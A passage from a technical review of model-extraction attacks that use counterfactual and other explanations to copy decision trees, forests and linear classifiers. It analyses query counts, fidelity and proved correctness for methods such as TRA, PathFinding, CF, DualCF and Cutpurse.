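A copier may run out of money or lose access to the service before TRA has emptied its queue. Because TRA is an anytime algorithm, the copier can stop it at any moment and still have a usable classifier. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys such algorithms for tasks where computing the best answer would take too long or cost too much. PathFinding is not an anytime algorithm, because its list of leaves covers only part of the input space until it finishes.

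### Provisional labels

Each cut separates the query point *x* from the counterfactual *x′*. TRA gives each part the label of the point it contains. These labels are provisional until the oracle confirms the boxes. If the target has only two labels, the copier knows the label of *x′* without a query. If it has more, finding that label may take an extra query per cut.

A provisional label is correct for at least one point in its box, so it is correct for the whole box if the target gives every point there the same label. The query that later confirms such a box doesn't change the copy's predictions. When each counterfactual changes one feature, *L* of the 2*L* − 1 queries, more than half, are confirmations of this kind. The copier can't skip these confirmations, because only the oracle's reply shows whether a box needs another cut.

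Khouna and colleagues state the rule for two parts, but a counterfactual that changes two features may leave a third part that contains neither the centre nor the counterfactual. For example, if the model predicts A only where both features are at most 0.4, the box with *x*₁ ≤ 0.4 and *x*₂ > 0.4 is such a part. The copier has to guess its label, and a wrong guess makes the copy wrong on 24% of the square until a query in that box corrects it.

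### A correct copy and a proved copy

The unit-square target predicts A if *x*₂ ≤ 0.4. Above that line it predicts B if *x*₁ ≤ 0.7 and A otherwise. The table shows the copy's fidelity over uniform inputs and the proved share, which is the fraction of the input space in finished boxes, over the course of TRA's five queries.

| Query | Box | Result | Uniform fidelity | Proved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
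| 1 | whole square | cut at *x*₂ = 0.4 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | *x*₂ > 0.4 | cut at *x*₁ = 0.7 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | *x*₂ ≤ 0.4 | finished, label A | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 | *x*₁ ≤ 0.7 and *x*₂ > 0.4 | finished, label B | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 5 | *x*₁ > 0.7 and *x*₂ > 0.4 | finished, label A | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the first query, the copy predicts B everywhere above 0.4. It is wrong in the upper right box, which has an area of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The second query finds the missing threshold, which makes the copy identical to the target.

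The first two answers don't prove this, because they would also fit a target that predicts B in the bottom left corner of the square. The last three queries rule out every such alternative without changing any predictions.

Uniform fidelity is the sum of two parts:

uniform fidelity = proved share + share of the space where an unfinished box has the correct label

The second part can't be negative, so the proved share is a lower bound on uniform fidelity. The copier can calculate this bound without further queries. For each finished box, it multiplies the fractions of the features' ranges that the box covers, then adds up the results for all the boxes. Measuring fidelity directly requires the target's labels for a test sample, so checking the copy here with 3,000 test points would take 600 times as many queries as making it.

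The bound holds only if every answer of "none" is true. A false "none" in the second query would have given a proved share of 1.00 when the fidelity was only 0.82.

If the oracle always returns the nearest counterfactual, its answers prove slightly more than the table shows. The first counterfactual is 0.1 from the centre, so every point closer to the centre than that must have the label B. This disc covers about 3% of the square. If the oracle guarantees only local optimality, its answer doesn't prove the labels in the disc, and its choice of counterfactual also affects early fidelity. If it had answered the first query with the point just beyond (0.7, 0.5), the copy's fidelity after that query would have been 0.72.

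### The order of the queue

The order in which TRA takes boxes from the queue determines how the fidelity and the proved share rise, but it doesn't affect the total number of queries. Even a breadth-first run leaves some choice of order. If the lower part of the square enters the queue before the upper part, the second and third queries swap. After two queries, the fidelity is still 0.82, but the proved share is already 0.40.

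The effect is much larger on a chessboard with 64 equal squares. The centre of any box with more than one square lies on a grid line, so each cut halves the box. Until a box is cut, its provisional label is wrong for half of it. Once a box has shrunk to a single square, its provisional label is correct. The table compares breadth-first order with depth-first order, in which TRA finishes one part before it starts the other.

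| Queries | Breadth-first: fidelity | Breadth-first: proved share | Depth-first: fidelity | Depth-first: proved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 96 | 1.000 | 0.516 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| 127 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In breadth-first order, TRA makes all 63 cuts before its first confirmation, so the copy is exact after query 63, but the copier has not yet proved that any part of it is correct. In depth-first order, the copy becomes exact only at query 125, but the share of the space proved correct grows from the seventh query onwards. Here, a copier who wants a working product would choose breadth-first order, and one who needs a guarantee for part of the space would choose depth-first order.

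Khouna and colleagues chose breadth-first order because it explores evenly and gave good early fidelity in preliminary experiments. They suggest that a best-first order, which would start with the most promising box, could do better. For example, a copier with real inputs could start with the box containing the most of them.

### Why *k* queries guarantee no particular fidelity

The theorems about TRA cover only finished runs. None gives a minimum fidelity after *k* queries, and a small example shows why a general minimum is impossible. Suppose a target with one feature between 0 and 1 predicts A up to 0.48, then B up to 0.49, A up to 0.52 and B above that. TRA queries 0.5, which has the label A, and the nearest counterfactual is 0.49. The copy now predicts B up to 0.49, which is correct only above 0.48, and A above 0.49, which is correct only up to 0.52. Its fidelity is 4%, whereas always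 predicting A would give 51%.

An adversary can place similar strips around the points of every later query. So for any *k*, there is a target for which the copy's fidelity is close to zero after *k* queries, although the target needs more split levels as *k* grows.

Fidelity can also fall during a run. Suppose a target predicts B up to 0.4 and A above, except for a strip of B between 0.75 and 0.80. The first query finds the threshold at 0.4, which gives a fidelity of 0.95. When TRA examines the upper part, it finds the threshold at 0.75 and provisionally labels everything beyond it B, so fidelity drops to 0.80. The proved share never falls, because TRA doesn't reopen finished boxes.

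For some other models, a theorem does relate fidelity to the number of queries. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) proved one in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* for binary classifiers in which the region for one label is convex and has a smooth boundary. For a large number *n* of random counterfactual queries, the expected error over uniform inputs is at most of order *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)), where *d* is the number of features. Tree models don't meet these conditions, because their boundaries have corners and their regions need not be convex.

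### Measuring fidelity

Without such a theorem, we can only find out how good an unfinished copy of a tree or forest is by measuring it. After every 20 queries, Khouna and colleagues compared each copy with its target on 3,000 points drawn uniformly from the input space, and they averaged the results over all the targets. For attacks that train a surrogate, *SoK* recommends reporting such curves of fidelity against queries and comparing the number of queries needed to reach a fixed fidelity.

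An average over targets can hide failures. If the mean fidelity over 40 targets is 0.95, every copy may have a fidelity of 0.95, or 38 may be perfect and two completely wrong. The sample size also limits the precision of each measurement. If a copy's true fidelity is 0.82, a measurement on 3,000 points will usually fall within 1.4 percentage points of it. If copy and target agree on all 3,000, we can be 95% confident that they differ on less than 0.1% of the space.

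Uniform fidelity is defined only once the range of each feature is fixed. Suppose a surrogate of a loan model is wrong for every income between 30 and 40 and correct otherwise. Its uniform fidelity is 90% if incomes range from 0 to 100, but 99% if they range from 0 to 1,000.

Real inputs are rarely uniform, so fidelity on them can differ from uniform fidelity. After the first query in the unit-square example, the copy is wrong only in the upper right box, which has 18% of the area, so its uniform fidelity is 82%. Its fidelity on real inputs is 50% if half of them fall in that box, and 99% if only 1% do.

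In the results of Tramèr and colleagues, agreement between copy and target was sometimes lower on test data than on uniform inputs and sometimes higher. It was lower for the spam copy, but higher for the copy of the steak survey tree made from complete inputs (92.45% on test data and 86.40% on uniform inputs). The copy of the GSS survey tree made from inputs with blanks agreed with its target on 100.00% of the test data but 99.65% of the uniform inputs, so a check on the test data alone would have suggested that the copy was exact.

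*SoK* prefers uniform inputs for claims of functional recovery, because real data may never reach some branches of a tree. But a uniform sample can miss the branches that matter most in practice. If most real inputs lie in the lowest tenth of the range on each of four features, that region is 0.01% of the space, and a uniform sample of 10,000 points will contain about one point from it. The spam tree had 46 features, so such crowding probably explains its result. Fidelity on uniform inputs may stay close to fidelity on real data when there are few features. In Khouna and colleagues' experiments with forests on the COMPAS data, which has five features, average fidelities on uniform and test data differed by at most about two percentage points.

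A claim about an unfinished copy should therefore include both measures. The copier can also calculate the proved share for a sample of real data, as the fraction of its inputs that lie in finished boxes. This is again a lower bound on fidelity for that sample, and calculating it doesn't require the target's labels.

### Surrogates with similar fidelity

Even on a single data set, a fidelity figure doesn't show which decisions the surrogate gets wrong. Suppose a surrogate has 95% fidelity on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom belong to a minority. The 50 differing decisions could be spread evenly, or they could affect half of the minority and nobody else.

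Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how much surrogates of similar fidelity can vary. Their targets were neural networks for three tasks with US census data, three with medical images and one with financial text. They trained each target on 60% of the data, used 20% for the attack and kept 20% for testing. One attack, Knockoff Nets, chooses its queries adaptively. The other attack sends the target a fixed set of inputs and trains the surrogate on the probabilities returned.

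They then made slightly different versions of each surrogate using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. They sampled 5,000 versions, or 500 for the text task, at each of ten dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.10. They measured *ambiguity*, the share of inputs on which at least one version disagrees with a reference model, and *discrepancy*, the largest share of inputs on which any single version disagrees with it.

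| Task | Dropout rates for the last two columns | Fidelity to the target | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | up to 0.03 | mostly above 0.85 | 0.20–0.74 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Employment | up to 0.03 | above 0.94 | 0.28–0.65 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Same home as a year ago | up to 0.03 | above 0.94 | 0.40–1.00 | close to 0 |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | up to 0.10 | about 0.96 | 0.30–0.74 | below 0.044 |

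On the text task, fidelity stayed between 0.92 and 0.95, while ambiguity reached 0.87 at the higher dropout rates. Baltz and colleagues also compared outcomes for White and Black people in the census data. The gaps between the two groups varied considerably among versions of the income and employment surrogates, but much less among versions of the surrogate for the task about moving home.

The ambiguity figures overstate how much a surrogate is likely to differ from the reference in practice. If each of 5,000 versions disagreed with the reference on one person in 1,000, ambiguity could reach 100% while discrepancy was 0.1%. Sampling more versions can only raise ambiguity. A thief uses one surrogate, so discrepancy is a better measure of the likely difference, and it is at most 10% in the table.

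Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity does not make a surrogate interchangeable with its target, and they doubt that it gives a thief comparable economic leverage. They consider their estimates conservative, because each surrogate had the same architecture as its target and dropout explores only models close to the surrogate. They made only one surrogate per attack and data set, so the results don't show how much the copies of two independent thieves would differ. They didn't measure prices or revenue. Their results weaken the case for inferring a large commercial loss from high fidelity, but a surrogate that differs from its target on 5% of cases might still sell just as well.

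The proved share of an unfinished TRA copy limits this kind of variation. All tree models that fit the oracle's answers agree on the finished boxes, so with a proved share of 0.82, any two differ on at most 18% of uniformly drawn inputs. Once the queue is empty, only one function fits, and the copy treats every group exactly as the target does.

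## Query counts and fidelity measured in experiments

Khouna and colleagues compared TRA with three earlier attacks. PathFinding also makes exact copies of single trees. CF and DualCF train a surrogate on counterfactuals, with no guarantee that it will match the target.

### Training a surrogate on counterfactuals

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) introduced CF. The copier sends the service a set of inputs and receives a label and a counterfactual for each. Both the input and the counterfactual become training examples, so 1,000 queries give 2,000 examples. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the copier can send them all at once, but TRA can't choose its next boxes until it has the answer for the box it is cutting.

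The first tests of CF used small neural networks as targets, trained on three data sets: Adult (whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000), COMPAS (whether an offender in Florida would reoffend within two years) and Default Credit (whether a Taiwanese credit card user would miss payments). The counterfactuals came from DiCE, a search program that isn't guaranteed to find the nearest one. The table shows fidelity on test data when the copier had records from the same source as the training data. The last column is for a surrogate trained on labels alone.

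| Data set | CF, 100 queries | CF, 1,000 queries | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 labels) |
| COMPAS | 87–89% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 labels) |
| Default Credit | 97% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 labels) |

The surrogates trained on labels are a weak baseline for CF because they probably learned little more than to predict the more common label. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% of the credit card users did not default. The surrogates had accuracies of 76.1% and 77.9%, almost exactly what a model would score by giving everyone that label. CF avoids this failure because each input comes with a counterfactual that has the opposite label, so both labels are equally common in its training set.

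The same comparison suggests that giving everyone the same label would achieve about 81% fidelity on Adult. CF reached 84–86%, only a few points more, with 1,000 queries when the copier knew nothing about the data and queried random inputs. It reached about 93% when the copier knew how common each value of each feature was.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) addresses a bias in surrogates trained on counterfactuals. Suppose a lender approves incomes of at least 40 (in thousands of dollars), and the copier queries an applicant with an income of 20. The nearest counterfactual is 40. Standard software for training decision trees puts a threshold halfway between neighbouring examples with different labels, here at 30, so the surrogate wrongly approves everyone between 30 and 40. DualCF also requests the counterfactual of that counterfactual, which is just below 40. These two points lie on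 either side of the boundary, so the surrogate's threshold is almost exactly right.

The second request uses another query, so a fixed number of queries covers half as many starting inputs. In experiments on five data sets, with 100 runs, DualCF needed fewer queries than CF to reach the same fidelity. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* reduces the same bias without the second request by treating counterfactuals differently from ordinary examples during training.

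### The targets and the budgets

In their own experiments, Khouna and colleagues trained decision trees on five data sets, each with two labels. They replaced each categorical feature with one yes/no feature per category. The last column counts these and the features that were yes/no from the start.

| Data set | Records | Features after this step | Yes/no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | 41 | 36 |
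| COMPAS | 5,278 | 5 | 3 |
| Credit Card | 29,623 | 14 | 3 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 19 | 13 |
| Student Performance | 395 | 43 | 30 |

The experiments used 40 target trees per data set, with five random seeds for each depth limit from 4 to 10 and five for trees with no limit. Each tree was trained on 60% of the records, and another 20% were used to choose how strongly to prune it. Pruning removes splits that add too little accuracy, so the targets may be much smaller than their depth limits allow. The random forests had 5, 25, 50, 75 or 100 trees, with five seeds per size, and were trained only on the COMPAS data. The figures here are from the July 2025 version of the paper, because some node counts in the February version differ.

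TRA ran until its queue was empty, and OCEAN found the nearest counterfactual in each box. PathFinding searched to a precision of 0.00001. CF and DualCF could use 50 queries per node of the target tree.

A tree with *L* leaves has 2*L* − 1 nodes, including the leaves. If each counterfactual changes one feature, TRA also makes 2*L* − 1 queries, or one per node of the copy. If the copy is no larger than the target, the query budget for CF and DualCF is at least 50 times what TRA needs.

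### Results for single trees

On all five data sets, TRA had higher average fidelity on 3,000 uniform points than CF and DualCF for any number of queries. It also reached 100% fidelity with orders of magnitude fewer queries.

However, TRA could confine each search to a box, while CF and DualCF used ordinary counterfactuals. *Cutpurse* notes that deployed explanation services rarely offer this option. The experiments therefore show the advantage of TRA and its oracle together, but not how well a surrogate would do if the attacker building it could also choose the boxes.

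TRA also usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding. Part of this difference comes from the counterfactuals TRA receives as answers. On a continuous feature with a range of length 1, PathFinding needs 17 queries to find a threshold that a counterfactual reveals in one.

The gap was smaller for large trees on Adult and Student Performance, the two data sets with the most features. Khouna and colleagues don't explain why, but the worst-case analysis suggests a reason. TRA may have to find the same split level again in many boxes, and the number of boxes can double with each additional feature. PathFinding doesn't cut the target's leaves into smaller pieces, and its query count depends on the number of leaves.

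In an extreme case, the single-branch tree with 21 labels and one split level on each of 20 features, TRA needs 2,097,151 queries to copy the tree. If each of the 21 leaves has its own identifier, PathFinding makes one search per leaf and feature. Each search takes at most 19 queries, two for the ends of the range and 17 for the halving, for a total of about 21 × 20 × 19 = 7,980 queries, less than 1% of TRA's. Trained trees are not designed to be hard for TRA, but most features in Adult and Student Performance are yes/no, so they can have only one split level each. A large tree on these data can therefore have its split levels spread over many features, which is where TRA can waste the most queries.

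### Why optimal counterfactuals made worse training data

Before comparing the attacks, Khouna and colleagues looked for the best configuration of CF and DualCF. They tried three surrogates: a neural network with two layers of 20 units, a model of the same type as the target with default settings, and a model of that type with the target's own settings, such as its maximum depth. The neural network did worst because its boundaries don't naturally run parallel to the axes. Knowing the target's settings did not help, and copying its depth limit sometimes made the surrogate slower to reach very high fidelity. Aïvodji and colleagues had also found no significant advantage in knowing the architecture of a target neural network.

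Both attacks were also run with counterfactuals from DiCE and with the nearest counterfactuals from OCEAN. For the same number of queries, the surrogates trained on DiCE's counterfactuals usually had higher fidelity, although OCEAN's counterfactuals are better explanations.

Khouna and colleagues attribute this to diversity. The nearest counterfactuals for many inputs in the same region lie along the same few stretches of boundary, so the training set contains little from elsewhere. DiCE's counterfactuals are often far from the query, in other regions of the target, and reveal labels where the copier has not yet tried.

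The bias that DualCF tries to correct may also contribute. For the applicant with an income of 20, the nearest counterfactual, at 40, led to a surrogate threshold of 30, halfway between the two. If DiCE had instead returned an income of 55, which is a worse explanation because it is farther from 20, the surrogate's threshold would have been 37.5, much closer to the true one.

A surrogate benefits from a nearest counterfactual only if the training method uses the fact that the counterfactual marks the boundary. TRA does this by taking the threshold directly from the counterfactual, whereas CF only adds it to the training set as another labelled point.

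DiCE did not always outperform OCEAN. With 3,000 queries against the COMPAS forests, DualCF's average fidelity on test data was 0.98 to 0.99 with DiCE and 1.00 with OCEAN. CF reached 1.00 with either, so DualCF's second counterfactual brought no benefit in that test.

### Results for random forests

The table shows the averages for the forests. TRA made an exact copy in every case.

| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Nodes per tree | TRA's queries |
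|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 97 | 73.6 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 183 | 138.8 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 183 | 147.6 |
| 75 | 7,317 | 98 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 18,369 | 184 | 129.6 |

The largest forests had 38 times as many nodes as the smallest, but TRA needed only 1.8 times as many queries. Khouna and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for individual forests and found that the number of queries grew as the number of nodes to the power 0.38. On this curve, doubling the number of nodes raises the number of queries by 30%. They attribute the slow growth to redundant splits in large forests, which a smaller equivalent tree does not need.

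The number of queries seems to depend more on the size of the individual trees than on how many there are. Forests with about 97 nodes per tree averaged 74 and 95 queries, and those with about 183 averaged between 130 and 148. From 25 trees to 100, the total number of nodes quadrupled but the average query count fell slightly. With only five forests of each size, the fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding trees of the same size made these forests harder to copy.

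If each counterfactual changed only one feature, the copy had as many nodes as there were queries. Under that assumption, the copy of a forest with 100 trees had about 130 nodes, fewer than an average tree in that forest.

### How small the COMPAS input space is

These forests had very few possible inputs. The COMPAS data, as Khouna and colleagues prepared them, have three yes/no features and two ordinal ones, whose values are steps on a scale. If the ordinal features have *a* and *b* values, the number of distinct inputs is

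2 × 2 × 2 × *a* × *b* = 8*ab*

The paper does not give *a* and *b*. There would be 960 inputs with 3 and 40 values, for example, and 800 with 10 values each.

With only 960 possible inputs, TRA can never produce more than 960 boxes, so it makes at most 1,919 queries however large the model is. The number of queries therefore cannot keep growing as a power of the number of nodes, and it seems to have leveled off already in the results for 25 to 100 trees.

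Because no feature is continuous, a copier could also reproduce the model exactly, with proof, without counterfactuals, by requesting the label of each of the 960 possible inputs. TRA's 130 queries are about a seventh as many, but this saving is far smaller than the comparison with 18,369 nodes suggests.

The high fidelity of CF and DualCF on these forests is not surprising either, since their 3,000 queries would be more than three for every possible input, and each query also returns a counterfactual. The 3,000 uniform test points would still be a very thorough check, because they would include about 96% of all inputs.

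Forests with continuous features could behave differently, because each tree learns from a different sample of the records and may place its thresholds at slightly different values. Adding trees can therefore keep adding split levels. In the forests of ten small trees that Vidal and colleagues studied, the smallest equivalent tree had fewer leaves than the forest for COMPAS, but almost 15 times as many for the breast cancer data. A provider whose forest uses continuous features therefore can't rely on the exponent of 0.38.

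### Models and quantities left untested

The theory covers gradient boosting, but the experimental results don't include it, so they don't show how many queries it takes to reconstruct a boosted model. The forest results are a poor guide because boosted trees are trained to correct the errors of earlier ones, whereas the trees in a forest are trained separately and often repeat the same splits.

All the data sets have two labels, so the experiments also left out the targets with the highest competitive ratios, which need many labels. Khouna and colleagues do not report the offline optimum for any trained model, so their results show how many queries TRA made but not how many fewer a verifier who knew the model would have needed.

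### Separating the parts of an explanation

Comparisons between whole attacks rarely show how much the explanation contributed. *SoK*, which reviews 25 attacks that use explanations, does not rank extraction methods across papers because many comparisons change the query strategy, auxiliary data and surrogate at once. It recommends testing the same attacker with and without the explanation. It also asks researchers to state what they count as a query, since some explanation methods evaluate the target many times to answer a single request.

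*Cutpurse* applied this kind of test to two other common forms of explanation, SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. LIME sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins, then fits a simple model around the input. A LIME explanation might be that an income between 30 and 45 counted against the applicant, which reveals an influential feature and the edges of a bin.

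An earlier attack called Autolycus uses both pieces of information. It starts with a few records, changes their most influential features one at a time, and queries the model with the changed records. With LIME, it places the new values just outside the bin. It then trains a surrogate on all the answers.

The study covered six data sets and five kinds of target model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, the main experiments retrained the target on ten different splits of the data. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small breast cancer data set. The service returned probabilities as well as labels, and the surrogate was always the same kind of model as the target.

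The researchers replaced the ranking of influential features with a random choice, which made almost no difference to fidelity on average. Compared with random choice, SHAP's ranking changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), and LIME's changed it by −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). Some individual effects were large, in both directions. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression.

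The bin edges were more useful. They raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by 38 points for decision trees on the crop data, which have seven continuous features and 17 labels. But LIME's default bin edges are quartiles, the values that divide a set of background records into four equal groups. They depend on those records and not on the target, so a copier with similar records can calculate them without querying the service.

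In the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, the copier's own quartiles worked at least as well on average as the service's. For decision trees on the crop data, one record per label was enough to match the gain. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points, only when the copier had records from fewer than half of the labels.

The researchers then built an attack, also called Cutpurse, that uses no explanations. It computes its own bin edges, generates varied inputs to reach more of the space, and searches for boundaries by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different labels. The table shows its average fidelity on test data for trees and forests. "Edges withheld" means that Autolycus received LIME's ranking but not its bin edges.

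| Data set | Target | Autolycus, edges withheld | Autolycus with LIME | Cutpurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | tree | 39.7% | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Crop | forest | 59.5% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Pen-written digits | tree | 32.6% | 42.7% | 49.6% |
| Pen-written digits | forest | 50.5% | 51.2% | 73.4% |
| Adult | tree | 68.4% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Adult | forest | 78.9% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Nursery | tree | 89.9% | 90.5% | 88.7% |
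| Nursery | forest | 90.3% | 90.8% | 88.7% |

Over the four data sets with continuous features and all five kinds of target, Cutpurse was 6.9 points better than Autolycus with LIME and 16.3 points better than Autolycus without the bin edges. On the two data sets with only categorical features, including nursery, it was 2.5 points worse than Autolycus with LIME. With only 100 queries, Cutpurse sometimes did worse than Autolycus, because it can use up to 55 of them on its varied inputs and boundary searches.

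None of these copies is close to exact. The copy of the digit tree matched its target on half of the test cases. The copy of the Adult tree matched on 71.2%, and a surrogate that predicted the lower income for everyone would probably have done better. On all but one data set, Cutpurse copied forests at least as well as single trees, although an exact copy of a forest can be much larger. Averaging over many trees may smooth out small regions that a surrogate would otherwise miss.

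*Cutpurse* limits its conclusions to the default forms of LIME and SHAP on tabular data, and they should not be extended to counterfactuals. A copier can calculate quartiles from similar records because they don't depend on the target, but has to query the service to locate a decision boundary, which does.

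## Linear models, curved boundaries and neural networks

TRA would never finish copying the lender who approves everyone whose income is at least four times their debt, because that boundary is a slanted line. But a copier who knows the boundary is straight can find it with a single counterfactual.

### One counterfactual for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each of the *d* features of an input *x* by a weight and adds up the results. It approves *x* if *a* · *x* ≥ *b*, where *a* is the list of weights and *b* is a fixed threshold. The boundary is a line for two features and a plane for three. Multiplying *b* and all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so the copier only has to find the boundary and which side the model approves. Logistic regression also belongs to this class, because the probability it computes rises with the weighted total.

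*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved that one nearest counterfactual reveals the boundary if the distance is differentiable. For such a distance, the points equally far from *x* form a surface without corners or edges. The standard example is straight-line distance, for which this surface is a sphere.

Suppose the oracle returns *x′* as the nearest counterfactual to *x*. Every point closer to *x* than *x′* has the same label as *x*, so the boundary cannot enter the ball around *x* that has *x′* on its surface. The boundary is flat and touches the ball at *x′*. Only one flat surface does this, and it is perpendicular to the line from *x* to *x′*. The copier can therefore use

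*a* = *x′* − *x* and *b* = *a* · *x′*

The lender who requires an income of at least four times the debt refuses an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 13 (in thousands of dollars). The nearest counterfactual is an income of 36 and a debt of 9. Subtracting the applicant's values from these gives *a* = (1, −4), and *b* = 36 − 4 · 9 = 0. The applicant's label shows which side of the boundary the lender refuses, so the copier has the rule "income − 4 · debt ≥ 0". Otto and colleagues count that label as a second query, while Khouna and colleagues count a label and its counterfactual as one query.

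Under the second convention, this attack has a competitive ratio of 1, because someone who already knew the model would also need one query to confirm it. An adversary could defeat the attack by placing the boundary exactly through the first query point, since the counterfactual would then be the point itself and give no direction. If the copier draws the point at random, this happens with probability zero.

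The ratio is higher if the service explains only refusals. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* shows that *n* random queries then recover a linear model with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*, where *v* is the share of the input space that the model refuses. If the lender refuses a fifth of the space, the copier needs five queries on average to find a refused applicant, and 14 for a probability of at least 95%. A verifier needs only one query because it can name a refused applicant from the start. The expected ratio is therefore 1/*v*, which grows without limit as refusals become rarer.

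The attack also depends on an exact oracle. Suppose the service used a quick search and returned an income of 38 and a debt of 9. The lender would approve this input, but it is not the nearest one the lender would approve. The copier would calculate *a* = (3, −4) and *b* = 78. This copy refuses an applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 2, whom the lender approves, and the copier could not detect the mistake from the service's answer. For TRA, a badly placed counterfactual only increases the number of queries. Otto and colleagues also assume that every feature can take any value, so their theorems do not cover categorical features or explanations in which some features must stay the same.

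### Distances with corners

Many services could measure distance by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change. Both distances are polyhedral. With two features, the points at a given distance from *x* form a diamond under the sum and a square under the largest change.

When distance is the sum of absolute changes, the points at a given distance from an applicant form a diamond. A straight boundary can touch a corner of this diamond at many different angles, so the counterfactual no longer reveals the slope. For example, the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 13 gets the counterfactual (35, 8.75), which changes only the debt because each dollar of debt counts four times as much as a dollar of income. The copier learns one point on the boundary and that debt has at least as much weight as income. The rule "income − 5 · debt ≥ −8.75" would have produced the same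 counterfactual.

In a model with *d* features, *d* points in general position determine a flat boundary, so the number of queries grows with the number of features. The copier has to choose the queries carefully. An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 20 would also get (35, 8.75), so that query would be wasted. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 13 gets (50, 12.5), and the line through the two counterfactuals is the lender's rule.

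Otto and colleagues avoid wasted queries by first finding the direction in which the oracle moves an input. The copier then queries one point in that direction and *d* − 1 points in directions perpendicular to it. This takes *d* + 1 queries in total, or 21 for 20 features. If the boundary passes through the first points the copier tries, the total can reach 2*d* − 1.

The competitive ratio stays close to 1. Suppose distance is the sum of absolute changes and one feature has a larger weight than any other. Each counterfactual then changes only that feature and gives one equation for the boundary. With fewer than *d* equations, a slightly tilted boundary would still fit every answer, so even the verifier needs *d* queries. The ratio is (*d* + 1)/*d*, or 1.05 for 20 features, provided that the first query point is not on the boundary. A polyhedral distance increases the number of queries for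 copying and for verification by almost the same amount.

### Robust counterfactuals

An ordinary counterfactual lies on the boundary, so a small change can reverse the decision again. A robust counterfactual is the nearest input that keeps the new label after any change up to a fixed size, called the margin. If the lender in the example used straight-line distance and a margin of √17, about 4.12, the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 13 would get the counterfactual (37, 5) instead of (36, 9).

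A robust counterfactual lies on the approved side of the boundary for a refused applicant and on the refused side for an approved one. For polyhedral distances, Otto and colleagues therefore pair each robust counterfactual with a label query to determine which side of it the boundary is on. This doubles the total to *d* + 1 counterfactuals and *d* + 1 labels, or 42 calls for 20 features. If each explanation already comes with its label, the total stays at *d* + 1 calls.

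For differentiable distances, Otto and colleagues require one robust counterfactual and one label. The copier can find the boundary without the label, because the boundary always lies between the applicant and the robust counterfactual. Moving back from (37, 5) towards (35, 13) by the margin gives (36, 9), as before. The copier still needs the label to know which side the lender approves, just as with an ordinary counterfactual.

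These results assume that the copier knows the margin. With straight-line distance, the copier can find it with a second query. An approved applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 1 gets the robust counterfactual (35, 13). The two robust counterfactuals are equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so their midpoint, (36, 9), is on the boundary.

### Labels alone and recorded decisions

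Lowd and Meek studied linear models in 2005, when the typical target was a spam filter. As Otto and colleagues recount, a copier who receives only labels can recover the weights to within a factor of 1 + *ε*, using a number of queries that grows with log(1/*ε*). The copier repeatedly halves the distance between an approved and a refused input, as PathFinding does for a threshold. In both cases, the result is never exact, so there is no finite certificate.

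An auditor might have a record of past decisions but no way to make new queries. Otto and colleagues show which other decisions can be proved from such a record. Suppose the lender approved an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 11 and refused one with an income of 35 and a debt of 13. Every linear model that fits these decisions also refuses an applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 15, who lies farther along the line from the approved applicant through the refused one. For any other applicant, the auditor can check whether the record proves a decision by solving a linear program, an optimization problem for which fast methods exist. The inputs with proved decisions play the same role as the finished boxes of an incomplete TRA copy.

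### Tangents to a curved boundary

The argument for a flat boundary also works locally for a smooth curve. The ball around *x* touches the curve at the nearest counterfactual *x′*, so the curve and the ball have the same tangent there. One counterfactual therefore gives a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction at that point.

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* uses these tangents to build a copy of the model when the approved region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside the region. The whole region then lies on one side of each tangent. The copier queries refused inputs, draws the tangents, and approves every input on the inner side of all of them. With two features, the copy's approved region is a polygon around the original one. The copy can wrongly approve an input just outside the original region, but it never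 refuses an input that the model approves.

Suppose the approved region is a disc with a radius of 0.4 in the middle of the unit square, and the tangent points are evenly spaced. Four tangents form a square with an area of 0.64, while the disc has an area of 0.503. The copy misclassifies the region between the two shapes, which is 13.7% of the input space. Eight tangents reduce the error to 2.8% and 16 reduce it to 0.7%.

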